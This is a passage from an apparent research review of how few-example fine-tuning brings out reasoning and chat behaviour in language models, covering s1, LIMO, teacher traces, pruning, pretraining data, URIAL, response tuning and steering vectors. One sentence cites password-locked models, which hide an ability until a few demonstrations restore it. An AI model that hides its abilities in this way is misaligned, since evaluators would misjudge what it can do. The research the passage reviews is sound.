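Yu and colleagues also found that adding incorrect solutions helped when correct ones were scarce. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 512 correct solutions averaged 20.4% on five mathematics tests. Adding five incorrect solutions for each correct one raised the average to 26.4%, but it also made the dataset six times as large and, with training fixed at 15 epochs, meant about six times as many updates. The gain shows that adding incorrect solutions is better than adding nothing, but not that it works as well as adding more correct ones.

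### Twenty traces and their substitutes

Du and colleagues tried to produce useful traces without a reasoning model and failed, even though this should be easy if neither the answers nor the keywords matter much.

Du and colleagues started with 50 problems from an online mathematics forum. QwQ generated 512 solutions to each, and they kept one correct solution per problem, usually between 3,000 and 4,000 tokens long. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on 20 of these solutions raised its score to 17.1% per attempt and 27.7% by majority vote. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a mathematics model more than twice the size that doesn't reason at length, scored 11.7% and 16.1%. They define "reasoning mode" as beating such a model by a significant margin after minimal training, so the term describes a score rather than a way of thinking.

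They then tried to replace QwQ's traces. They prompted Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to think aloud, doubt itself and check its work, with and without the 20 traces as examples. They also had it edit finished solutions to add checks and reflection. Finally, they asked experienced competition mathematicians to solve the 50 problems and write down their thinking in detail.

The human solutions went through four versions. The second added headings such as "But wait..." and "Let's try another approach", and the third added simple special cases. In the fourth, the writers put the steps in the order someone might discover them, because people tend to write up a solution after finding it.

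| Training data | Examples | Average tokens | Per attempt (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ traces | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3 | 33.6 |
| Prompted solutions, with example traces | 4,953 | 1,214 | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| The same, edited to add reflection | 4,953 | 1,345 | 12.4 | 15.8 |
| Human solutions, first version | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| Human solutions, fourth version | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5 | 13.3 |
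| Fourth version, edited by a model | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0 | 15.6 |
| No training, 20 traces in the prompt | | | 5.4 | 13.3 |

Training on nearly 5,000 prompted solutions gave worse results than training on 20 traces from QwQ. The prompted solutions were much shorter, which may be part of the reason, but the human solutions were almost as long as QwQ's traces and gave even worse results per attempt. Adding "But wait..." to them didn't help, and removing such phrases from QwQ's traces did almost no harm (18.7% per attempt and 33.2% by majority vote).

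Du and colleagues suspect that the human solutions varied too much in style because several people wrote them. Having a model edit the solutions made them more uniform and raised the score per attempt. The researchers still hope that carefully written human traces could work. The experiment shows that good traces are hard to write, but it used only 50 problems and one group of volunteers, so it doesn't settle whether people can write them.

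A different experiment gives a clue about what the useful traces contain. Yu and colleagues trained models on solutions averaging 426, 1,337 and 9,062 tokens. The longest were full of words such as "wait" and "alternatively". With the standard loss, which adds up $-\log p$ for each token, scores kept rising as the solutions became more complex. With an alternative loss that adds up $-p$, they fell sharply on the most complex set. The two losses differ in how strongly they push on unlikely tokens:

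$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p) = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta(-p)$$

A token the model gives a probability of 0.01 therefore counts 100 times as much under the standard loss as under the alternative. Yu and colleagues argue that such tokens are common where a trace backtracks or switches to a new idea, and that a model has to learn these shifts to reason coherently at length. This fits the claim about structure, though they didn't test those tokens separately.

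### Stronger models are not always better teachers

s1 improved when its training traces came from R1, a stronger model, instead of Gemini. But in *Beyond Scaling Law*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that a teacher's score can be a poor predictor of how useful its traces are. They had four models answer the s1K questions and trained the same student separately on each set of traces. The student was DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model, which could already reason at length and scored 65.6% on AIME 2024 and 53.5% on AIME 2025 before this training.

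| Teacher | Teacher, AIME 2024 (%) | Teacher, AIME 2025 (%) | Student, AIME 2024 (%) | Student, AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 76.3 | 67.3 | 79.6 | 73.2 |
| R1 | 79.2 | 70.0 | 74.0 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.8 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 85.7 | 81.5 | 78.8 | 68.8 |

QwQ-32B had the lowest scores of the four teachers but produced the best student. That student led the largest teacher's student by less than a point on AIME 2024, but QwQ's advantage over R1 also appeared with other students. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model fine-tuned in s1 and LIMO, scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 46.9% on AIME 2025 with R1's traces, close to the published scores of s1.1. With QwQ's traces, it scored 67.5% and 61.0%. Microsoft's phi-4 also did better on both contests with QwQ as its teacher, so the similarity between Qwen models can't be the only reason. However, phi-4 scored about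 four points higher on GPQA Diamond with R1's traces.

Wu and colleagues point out that QwQ's text was more predictable than R1's, with a mean token entropy of 0.48 compared with 0.71. Token entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over possible next tokens. More predictable text may be easier to learn from, which would fit the poor results from solutions by several human writers, but a comparison of two teachers can't establish the cause. Wu and colleagues recommend running a quick trial with each candidate teacher before choosing one.

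### Longer traces and shorter ones

Training on longer solutions helps up to a point. Du and colleagues trained separately on four sets of correct solutions to the same 50 problems. As the average solution length rose from 2,421 tokens to 4,008, 6,049 and 7,898, the majority-vote score rose from 27.0% to 34.0%, 34.8% and 37.1%. The score per attempt rose less, from 19.7% to a peak of 23.3% at about 6,000 tokens.

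Wu and colleagues found no such effect when they compared training on QwQ's longest and shortest answers to the same questions. The longest answers, which averaged 13,869 tokens, gave 78.1% on AIME 2024 and 74.4% on AIME 2025. The shortest, which averaged 8,202 tokens, gave 77.7% and 74.6%. The two results are compatible because even the shorter set was longer than any that Du and colleagues used, and the student here had already learned to reason at length.

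Some parts of a long trace may even do harm. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMOPro*, divided traces into steps that advance the solution and steps that check it, try another method or correct an error. They kept all the steps that advance the solution and scored each of the others by its effect on the perplexity of the correct answer:

$$\text{importance} = \log\frac{\text{perplexity without the step}}{\text{perplexity with the step}}$$

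If removing a check raises the perplexity from 1.2 to 1.5, its importance is 0.22. If the perplexity stays at 1.2, the importance is zero and the check is a candidate for removal.

| Training set | AIME 2024, original (%) | AIME 2024, pruned (%) | Change in response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | 37.9 | 42.1 | −29% |
| LIMO, 817 examples | 56.7 | 63.3 | −15% |
| LIMO, 800 examples | 66.3 | 71.2 | −12% |

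(The 37.9% score for s1 again shows how much results depend on the test procedure.) Each gain is small for a test of 30 problems, but accuracy also rose for all three datasets on AMC 2023 and GPQA Diamond. Xiao and colleagues compared published models trained on the original datasets with models they trained themselves on the pruned versions, so differences in training could have contributed to the gains.

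Pruning s1K removed only about 4% of its tokens. Removing a similar amount at random from the checking and correcting steps shortened responses on AIME nearly as much, but lowered accuracy to 36.7%. Cutting too many of these steps from LIMO also lowered accuracy. The model seems to benefit from some of the checks a teacher writes, but not all of them. LIMO's quality standard had called for "extremely frequent verification steps", and two of its authors also worked on *LIMOPro*.

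### Simple rules and random choice

For instruction following, a very simple rule can match careful curation. Zhao and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning on the 1,000 longest responses in Alpaca than on LIMA's hand-picked examples, and they propose this rule as a baseline that any new method should beat. The rule worked less well in s1, where training on the longest reasoning traces gave slightly worse results than s1K on MATH500 and probably on AIME. A reasoning trace may be long only because the model that wrote it was failing to solve the problem.

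Larger comparisons give little support to elaborate methods of selecting examples. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) used two instruction datasets with millions of examples to test selection methods that don't need an outside model. Almost none significantly beat random selection. Diversity mattered more than measured quality, and an example's length was a better measure of quality than more carefully designed measures. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that many methods did worse than random selection when selecting large datasets from large pools.

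These results don't transfer directly to 1,000 reasoning traces, because each poor example makes up a larger share of a small dataset, whereas a large random sample still contains plenty of good ones. Wu and colleagues found that selection helped at this scale. Cutting 830 correct QwQ traces to 237 on hard questions lowered scores by less than a point on AIME 2024 and about three points on AIME 2025. Adding several dissimilar solutions to each of those questions, for a total of 965 traces, raised the scores to 81.9% and 77.3%, slightly above those from the original 830.

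Still, training on random examples from a good pool helps a lot. On MATH500, the starting model for s1 scored 84.0%. Training on 1,000 random examples raised this to 90.6%, and training on s1K raised it to 93.0%, so nearly three-quarters of the improvement came without selecting for difficulty or diversity. On AIME 2024, the random examples gave 10 points of the 23-point improvement. Changing the teacher from R1 to QwQ while keeping the s1K questions raised the score by 10 points on AIME 2024 and 14 on AIME 2025.

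## What the model must already have learned before fine-tuning

After fine-tuning on the same 817 examples, one model scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 and another of the same size scored 10.0%. A high score therefore depends on what the model had already learned as well as on good questions and solutions. That earlier learning could be mathematical knowledge, habits such as checking and backtracking, or previous training on reasoning traces.

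### The same examples on two Qwen models

Ye and colleagues tested the LIMO hypothesis's condition about prior knowledge by fine-tuning an older Alibaba model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same examples they had used for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They say the two models have the same architecture and number of parameters, but that Qwen2.5 had much better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and programming.

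| Test | Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, after (%) | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before (%) | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 16.5 | 57.1 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 79.4 | 94.8 |

On both tests, the older model scored lower after fine-tuning than the newer model did before it. But Ye and colleagues give no starting scores for the older model, so the comparison may partly reflect that the newer model was better to begin with.

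The older model's AIME score before fine-tuning is missing, but it can't have been below zero, so the model gained at most 10 points, while the newer one gained 40.6. However, AIME is a poor test for a weak model, which could get much better at mathematics and still solve almost none of the problems. On MATH500 the newer model gained 15.4 points, and the older one gained more than that if it started below 45.0%. The experiment shows that these examples can't bring every 32-billion-parameter model to competition level, but it leaves open whether the older model learned less from them.

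The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of mathematical knowledge. Alibaba changed the pretraining data as a whole between the two versions and tuned each separately to follow instructions. Qwen2.5 may have had more mathematical knowledge or more practice at working step by step, and it may also have memorised some of the test problems.

*Generative AI Act II* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a survey that shares several authors with LIMO, acknowledges that gains from training on long reasoning vary widely between starting models. The survey leaves it to future work to measure which characteristics of a model predict the gain.

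### Small models and long solutions

One such characteristic is model size. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models on solutions to problems from the 7,500-problem MATH training set. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote a long solution to each problem, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote a short one. The researchers kept only the problems that both had solved, then trained each of the ten models separately on the long solutions and on the short ones. The table gives average scores over five mathematics tests.

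| Student | Long solutions (%) | Short solutions (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 |
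| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 |

Every model with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short solutions, and every larger model did better with long ones. Some of the differences are too small to mean much, because each model answered each problem only once and the average gives two tiny tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, as much weight as the others. Those two tests have 70 problems between them and account for 10.5 points of Qwen2.5-32B's 13.7-point average gain from long solutions. But that model also scored 13.2 points higher with long solutions on OlympiadBench, which is far larger. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 10.7 points lower on MATH and 7.9 lower on GSM8K with long solutions, so chance can't explain the small models' results either.

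Li and colleagues conclude that small models "do not consistently benefit" from long reasoning. But their table doesn't include scores from before fine-tuning, so it shows only that small models benefit less from long solutions than from short ones. They also used several times as many examples as s1 or LIMO.

The length of the model's answers may help explain what goes wrong. After training on long solutions, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote an average of 3,385 tokens per answer, compared with 576 after training on short ones. In one example it kept repeating itself and never stopped. Training on one long solution for every four short ones brought the average down to 1,249 tokens and raised the score to 45.9%, better than either kind of solution alone. So a small model can make some use of long reasoning, but training only on long solutions seems to be too much for it.

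The effect of model size may partly reflect how much a model already knows. The mathematics specialist Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct lost much less from training on long solutions than the general Qwen model of the same size. Li and colleagues suspect that small models lack knowledge of the subject, which would also fit the large gap between the two 32-billion-parameter models in the LIMO experiment.

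They also found that small base models generally had more trouble with long solutions than instruction-tuned versions did. This matters for s1 and LIMO, which both started from an instruction-tuned model. Larger base models may have less trouble, since Du and colleagues needed only 20 traces to get good results from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B.

### Checking and backtracking

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied reasoning habits using Countdown, a game that needs little mathematical knowledge. The player adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides a given set of numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

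Two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started with low scores and went through identical reinforcement learning for 250 steps. At around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

To explain the difference, Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, count four behaviours in the models' answers:

- **Verification:** checking a result, for example by comparing it with the target.
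- **Backtracking:** dropping an approach that isn't working and trying another.
- **Subgoal setting:** breaking the problem into intermediate steps.
- **Backward chaining:** starting from the target and working back to the given numbers.

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama did, and more often than Llama-3.1-70B, a model more than 20 times its size. Even that larger model seldom backtracked. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever appears in successful attempts, so it can do little to strengthen checking or backtracking in a model that almost never does either.

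This was only a correlation between two models, so Gandhi and colleagues tested it by adding the behaviours to the models. In a step they call priming, they fine-tuned each model for five epochs on a set of 1,000 Countdown solutions before starting reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote each set, with instructions to use certain behaviours and avoid the others.

The sets that included backtracking led to large improvements during reinforcement learning, and the primed Llama matched or beat the original Qwen. When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and verification but reduced the other two.

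Two control sets contained no real reasoning, with one leaving it empty and the other filling it with placeholder tokens to the same length as Claude's reasoning. Llama stayed at about 30–35% after training on either set, so its improvement can't have come from learning the format or from longer answers alone. Training on the empty reasoning harmed Qwen, which stopped using the behaviours it had started with.

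Gandhi and colleagues also primed Llama using only wrong solutions that contained the right behaviours. After reinforcement learning, it did as well as when they primed it on correct solutions. This agrees with the evidence that wrong reasoning traces can still be useful, but it is an easier test, because the reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and could correct bad habits the model learned from priming.

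A habit therefore doesn't have to be common in the starting model if a teacher can demonstrate it. Llama rarely backtracked at first, and 1,000 examples were enough to make it start. It did need to know the arithmetic beforehand. But the priming examples came from the same game as the test, and the final scores came after reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show how much the 1,000 examples alone would have improved Llama.

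This result and the finding that 3-billion-parameter models learn poorly from long solutions may both hold, because the tasks were very different. Gandhi and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, less than a third of the small Qwen model's average after training on QwQ's solutions. A small model may be able to learn to backtrack in a number game but still fail to follow competition mathematics solutions that are thousands of tokens long.

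### Reasoning examples in pretraining

Priming on Countdown might teach habits that work only in Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried to teach the habits with more general text. They first checked two collections of mathematical web text for these behaviours and found that verification and backtracking were rare even there.

They then made two datasets of 8.3 million tokens each from OpenWebMath, one of the collections, using documents that showed the behaviours for one dataset and documents that mostly didn't for the other. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. After further pretraining on the behaviour-rich set, Llama did about as well as Qwen when trained on Countdown. It improved much less after pretraining on the other set.

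This is better evidence that the habits carry over between tasks. But the Qwen model was explicitly told to include the behaviours when it rewrote the behaviour-rich set, so it may have added some that were not in the original web pages. The amount of text was also tiny for pretraining, less than twice the 4.7 million tokens in s1's 1,000 examples.

In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models, each on a trillion tokens. One was trained only on a general mixture of web text, mathematics and code. For the other three, reasoning examples in question-and-answer form made up a fifth of the tokens, or about 200 billion. That is more than 40,000 times as many tokens as in s1's dataset.

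The three models were trained on different sets of reasoning examples. One got a large and varied collection of uneven quality, one got 1.2 million carefully chosen examples with long chains of thought, and one got both. Akter and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models on the carefully chosen examples. They used harder tests after fine-tuning, so the two columns of scores below aren't comparable.

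| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average after pretraining (%) | Average after SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, with twice as much SFT data | | 34.0 |
| Carefully chosen examples | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied collection | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

(Akter and colleagues mostly quote 26.6% for the model without reasoning data, but this appears to be an average over several fine-tuning datasets. The 29.9% comes from the same fine-tuning data as the scores for the other three models.)

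Reinforcement learning didn't close the gap. Afterwards, the model that had been trained on both kinds of reasoning data averaged 56.7%, compared with 37.9% for the model trained on none. On AIME 2024 the scores were 45.2% and 12.3%. The gap was smaller on GPQA Diamond, where the scores were 31.7% and 28.2%.

Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can't make up for weak pretraining, because the model pretrained without reasoning data still trailed the other three after they doubled its fine-tuning data. This is a fairly weak test of such a strong claim, since doubling the data did help and a longer run might have helped more. But the model remained far behind the best one even after doubled fine-tuning on a dataset of more than a million examples, so 1,000 examples are unlikely to have been enough.

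The experiment can't show whether the reasoning data supplied knowledge or habits. It probably supplied both, because the large collection raised the average on two mathematics tests from 47.2% to 75.6% before any fine-tuning.

The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to latent ability. Adding the carefully chosen examples to the large collection made no difference to the average right after pretraining, but it gave the model a lead of more than four points after fine-tuning. Akter and colleagues describe this as a latent effect that fine-tuning unlocks. A simpler explanation for at least part of the lead is that the fine-tuning data consisted of the same carefully chosen examples, so the model was training again on examples it had already seen.

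### Recalling a trained format

The same thing could happen unintentionally when researchers fine-tune a recent model on 1,000 reasoning traces. If its pretraining data contained similar traces, the fine-tuning may only prompt the model to use a format it had already learned from many examples.

This is less of a worry for the original s1 and LIMO results. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, before Google or DeepSeek released the models whose traces s1 and LIMO used, so Qwen2.5 can't have learned from those traces. It may still have been trained on plenty of other worked solutions with checks and corrections, written by people or earlier models.

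Models from later in 2025 and from 2026 are harder to interpret because their pretraining data may already include reasoning examples like those used in fine-tuning. By April 2025, Xia and colleagues could list public collections of 114,000, 220,000 and a million examples written by R1, along with the s1 and LIMO datasets. Developers might add these to the pretraining data on purpose or collect them from the web by accident. Akter and colleagues say that developers increasingly add reasoning data before fine-tuning, and that most don't disclose what their leading models trained on.

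Suppose a base model has read a million of R1's reasoning traces among trillions of tokens of other text. It might still give short answers to questions, because short answers are more common in its data. If it were then fine-tuned on 1,000 more traces, it would start producing long reasoning almost at once. The ability would be latent in the usual sense, but the model would have learned it from 1,001,000 examples. Greenblatt and Roger's password-locked models are a close parallel, because a few demonstrations restored an ability they had learned in earlier training.

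Whether the pretraining data contained reasoning traces matters little to someone testing a model for dangerous abilities, because the ability is equally easy to bring out either way. But it matters a great deal to the claim that ordinary text is enough to teach a model to reason at length, with 1,000 examples needed only to draw that ability out. Leaked test problems inflate the score, whereas reasoning traces in pretraining can leave it accurate and still make the fine-tuning look more powerful than it was.

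Counting behaviours in the starting model's answers, as Gandhi and colleagues did, can show whether a habit is already present, but not where it came from. A proper test of its origin would require fine-tuning two models on the same 1,000 examples, with identical pretraining except for the reasoning traces. Akter and colleagues have suitable models but used far more fine-tuning data. Anyone without access to a model's pretraining data would have to train such a pair from scratch, for which Akter and colleagues used 512 Nvidia H100 chips.

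## What fine-tuning on few examples changes in the model

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can show what the training changed, even when the pretraining data is unknown. Researchers have compared the two versions token by token, left parts out of the training examples, and altered the network directly. Most of the results for chat models support the superficial alignment hypothesis. The results for reasoning are mixed, and much of the evidence comes from models fine-tuned on far more than 1,000 examples.

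### Which tokens change

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* describes a simple way to compare a base model with its tuned version:

1. Let the tuned model answer a question, always taking its most probable token.
2. At each position, give the base model the question and everything the tuned model has written so far.
3. Find where the tuned model's next token ranks in the base model's list of likely tokens.

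A token produced by the tuned model counts as unshifted if the base model ranks it first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower. When the chat version of Llama 2 7B answered 1,000 questions, 77.7% of its tokens were unshifted and 92.2% were in the base model's top three. Shifted tokens were similarly rare in two other pairs of models, where the tuned version had gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only.

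Most of the tokens that fine-tuning shifted had to do with style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry". In an answer about the Chihuahua, the base model would have chosen the same breed name and size figures as the fine-tuned model. The two models differed most in the first few tokens of an answer.

These percentages make the models look more alike than they are, because the base model always continues the tuned model's text and never has to start an answer itself. Once the tuned model has written "Thank you for asking! The", a direct answer is the natural continuation. Small differences per token also become large over a longer text. If two models agree on each token with a probability of 0.777, independently of the other tokens, they will write the same ten tokens only about 8% of the time.

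Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, raise a related objection that counting the tokens fine-tuning changes doesn't measure how hard it is to choose them. A weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which of the other moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated.

### Three examples in the prompt

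If tuning mostly adds a style, a prompt might supply that style instead. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* tests this with URIAL, a fixed 1,011-token prompt that goes before the user's question. The prompt describes a helpful and honest assistant and gives three sample questions with answers. The answers open by engaging with the question, usually continue with a detailed list, and end with a summary. One declines a harmful request and offers constructive suggestions instead.

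GPT-4 graded answers to 800 ordinary prompts for qualities such as helpfulness and factuality, and ChatGPT graded the safety of answers to 200 others. The table gives average scores out of 5.

| Base model | Simple template | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With URIAL, the weakest base model scored nearly as well as its tuned version, and the other two scored better than theirs. Ordinary sample answers, without the restyling or the description of an assistant, raised Llama 2 7B's score only to 3.18.

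Language models give higher grades for style, so URIAL's scores are probably somewhat inflated. Llama 2 7B's factuality score rose from 3.56 with ordinary samples to 4.16 with URIAL, although URIAL's three fixed examples can't have supplied the missing facts. Either the answers included more of what the model had already learned, or GPT-4 rated them as more accurate because they were polished. According to the paper, tuning may still be necessary for programming, mathematics and tasks where a model has to act in several steps.

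### Training without the instructions

Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on LIMA's responses with every instruction left blank, which they call response tuning. The training data still contained examples of good answers, but not what seems to be the most important part, the question each one belonged to.

A language model compared the response-tuned model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on the complete LIMA examples, with a correction for length. The response-tuned model won 43.3% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model won 2.4% against the same model. OLMo, whose developers hadn't deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining, did almost the same after response tuning, winning 43.7%. This makes it less likely that the models were just recalling a format from earlier instruction tuning.

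The base model must therefore have known already which answers go with which questions. To check this directly, Hewitt and colleagues took pairs of instructions and tested whether a model gave an instruction $x$ its own response $y$ with a higher probability than the response $y'$ to the other instruction:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) > p_\theta(y' \mid x)$$

The base version of Llama 2 7B gave the right response a higher probability than the wrong one in 80.4% of pairs, and the instruction-tuned version did so in 77.4%. Some of the failures may be cases where the wrong response was much shorter, since each extra token lowers a response's probability. The base model could therefore match answers to questions about as well as the tuned model could. But other continuations, such as more questions, were even more likely than the right answers, so the base model didn't give those answers.

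Hewitt and colleagues also fine-tuned on a single narrow task to test whether the model only needs to learn what good answers look like in general. The table shows how often each model beat the one fine-tuned on LIMA.

| Training data | Llama 2 7B (%) | OLMo 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| School mathematics | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
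| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

A model trained only to write poems used ordinary prose to answer a question about the names of US states. The models trained on school mathematics also gave ordinary answers, though they often ended them with the four hash signs that mark the final number in that dataset. Only the model trained on chess failed, replying to almost everything with a chess game.

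Finally, the researchers wrote three rules by hand and applied them to the base model without any training. The rules make the answer more likely to end as it gets longer, raise or lower the probabilities of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts, and penalise tokens that have already appeared. For each possible next token $w$ after the text $x$, the combined model multiplies two probabilities:

$$p(w \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)$$

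This model won 24.4% of comparisons, and dropping any one of the rules lowered this to between 10% and 16%. The rules contain no information about any question, so the answers must have come from the base model. But 24.4% is well below what response tuning achieved, and only one of the three sample answers in the paper is really good. Very simple changes can get a base model to answer, but LIMA's examples also make the answers better.

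### Changing only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, give "superficial" a precise meaning. Most of a language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, $h_t$. The output layer, a matrix $W$, then turns $h_t$ into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues call a change superficial if adjusting only the output layer can reproduce it:

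$$\text{scores}_t = (W + \Delta W)\,h_t$$

They kept the rest of the base model fixed and trained $\Delta W$ to bring its token probabilities as close as possible to those of the official chat version. The new output layer recovered the whole improvement on tests of toxicity and safety, but less of it on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy.

| Test | Llama 2 model | Base (%) | New output layer (%) | Chat version (%) |
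|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7B | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| GSM8K | 13B | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 7B | 34 | 66 | 68 |
| TruthfulQA | 13B | 23 | 55 | 71 |

Chen and colleagues report that the new output layer recovered, on average, 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% in truthfulness. One of their examples shows what was missing. Asked for the total price of some pastries, the base model added up the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, it calculated the cost of each item correctly but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat version correctly answered $694.

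A change of style can bring out an ability the model already has. Changing only the output layer, which can't do arithmetic, more than tripled the GSM8K scores because every token it selects becomes input for the unchanged layers. If an answer starts with "To find the total cost", those layers go on to work through the problem in steps, which they could already do.

One weakness of this definition is that it doesn't account for the size of a change. Llama 2 7B's output layer is a matrix of 32,000 by 4,096 numbers, or about 131 million, so a superficial change can still be large, while a tiny change in an earlier layer would count as deep. A 2026 proposal measures superficiality by the length of a program instead. The new layer also learned from the outputs of an extensively tuned model. Fine-tuning the whole 7B model on LIMA's 1,000 examples raised its GSM8K score only to 5.8% and made its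 answers slightly more toxic than the base model's.

### Reasoning models keep diverging

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, applied the token comparison to long reasoning. They took solutions written by DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model and counted how often much smaller Qwen models would have chosen a different token at the same point.

With chat models, disagreement falls as the answer goes on, but with the reasoning model it fell to about 20% of tokens, then rose to around 30% and stayed there. Most of the disagreement was at the start of sentences, where the reasoning model wrote words such as "Wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". The rate dropped from about 40% to 15% within the first few tokens of a sentence. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is not as superficial as instruction following.

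The comparison is weakened by a difference in size, since one model had 32 billion parameters and the others had 1.5 billion. But size can't explain the whole pattern, because a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on similar data agreed closely with the large one from start to finish.

A better objection is that persistent disagreement between the base and fine-tuned models may still be about style. A chat model sets its tone once, at the start, and the base model can then continue in that tone. A reasoning model instead chooses at each sentence whether to go on, check or change direction. The words that signal these choices matter little, since deleting them from training traces does almost no harm, but choosing the right moment to check or change direction might take skill.

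Li and colleagues also built a system in which the large model writes the first few tokens of a sentence and a smaller model finishes it. It kept 86–100% of the large model's performance on four tests and cut theoretical computation by 30–50%. This suggests that much of the large model's advantage comes from how it starts sentences. The result is weaker evidence for this where the smaller model was itself a reasoning model, which the method allows.

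### Steering a base model

If a base model can already check its work and backtrack, researchers should be able to make it do so without changing its parameters. One way is to add a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations. These are the intermediate results it computes as it processes text. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that adding such vectors could make DeepSeek's distilled models backtrack more often.

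Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used steering to find out what base models lack:

1. Sort the sentences in a reasoning model's traces into between five and 15 kinds of step, using an automatic method.
2. For each kind, train a steering vector that pushes the base model towards the reasoning model's next token.
3. Let the base model write a solution while the reasoning model reads along.
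4. Where the two would choose different tokens, use the reasoning model's activations to pick a vector, and add it to the base model's activations.

If this hybrid does as well as the reasoning model, the base model could already carry out the necessary steps and lacked only a signal for when to use them. Venhoff and colleagues measure how much of the gap between the base and reasoning models the hybrid closes. The table gives results on MATH500 for three reasoning models built on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B.

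| Reasoning model | Training | Base (%) | Hybrid (%) | Reasoning model (%) | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 59.8 |
| R1-Distill-32B | SFT on R1's outputs | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 14.8 |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14.3 |

Across four models trained with reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap on average while steering only about 5–12% of tokens. Across four distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues report that the hybrids closed 11% of the gap, though their individual results average about 8% if all three mathematics tests are included. In control runs on two of the reinforcement learning models, replacing the trained vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model, so the vectors' directions matter.

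The paper's title therefore describes reinforcement learning, not SFT, the method used for s1 and LIMO. Venhoff and colleagues think distillation teaches a model new ways of reasoning, because the teacher may use steps that the student can't already perform. The larger distilled models closed more of the gap, and the researchers attribute this to larger base models already being able to perform more of the teacher's steps.

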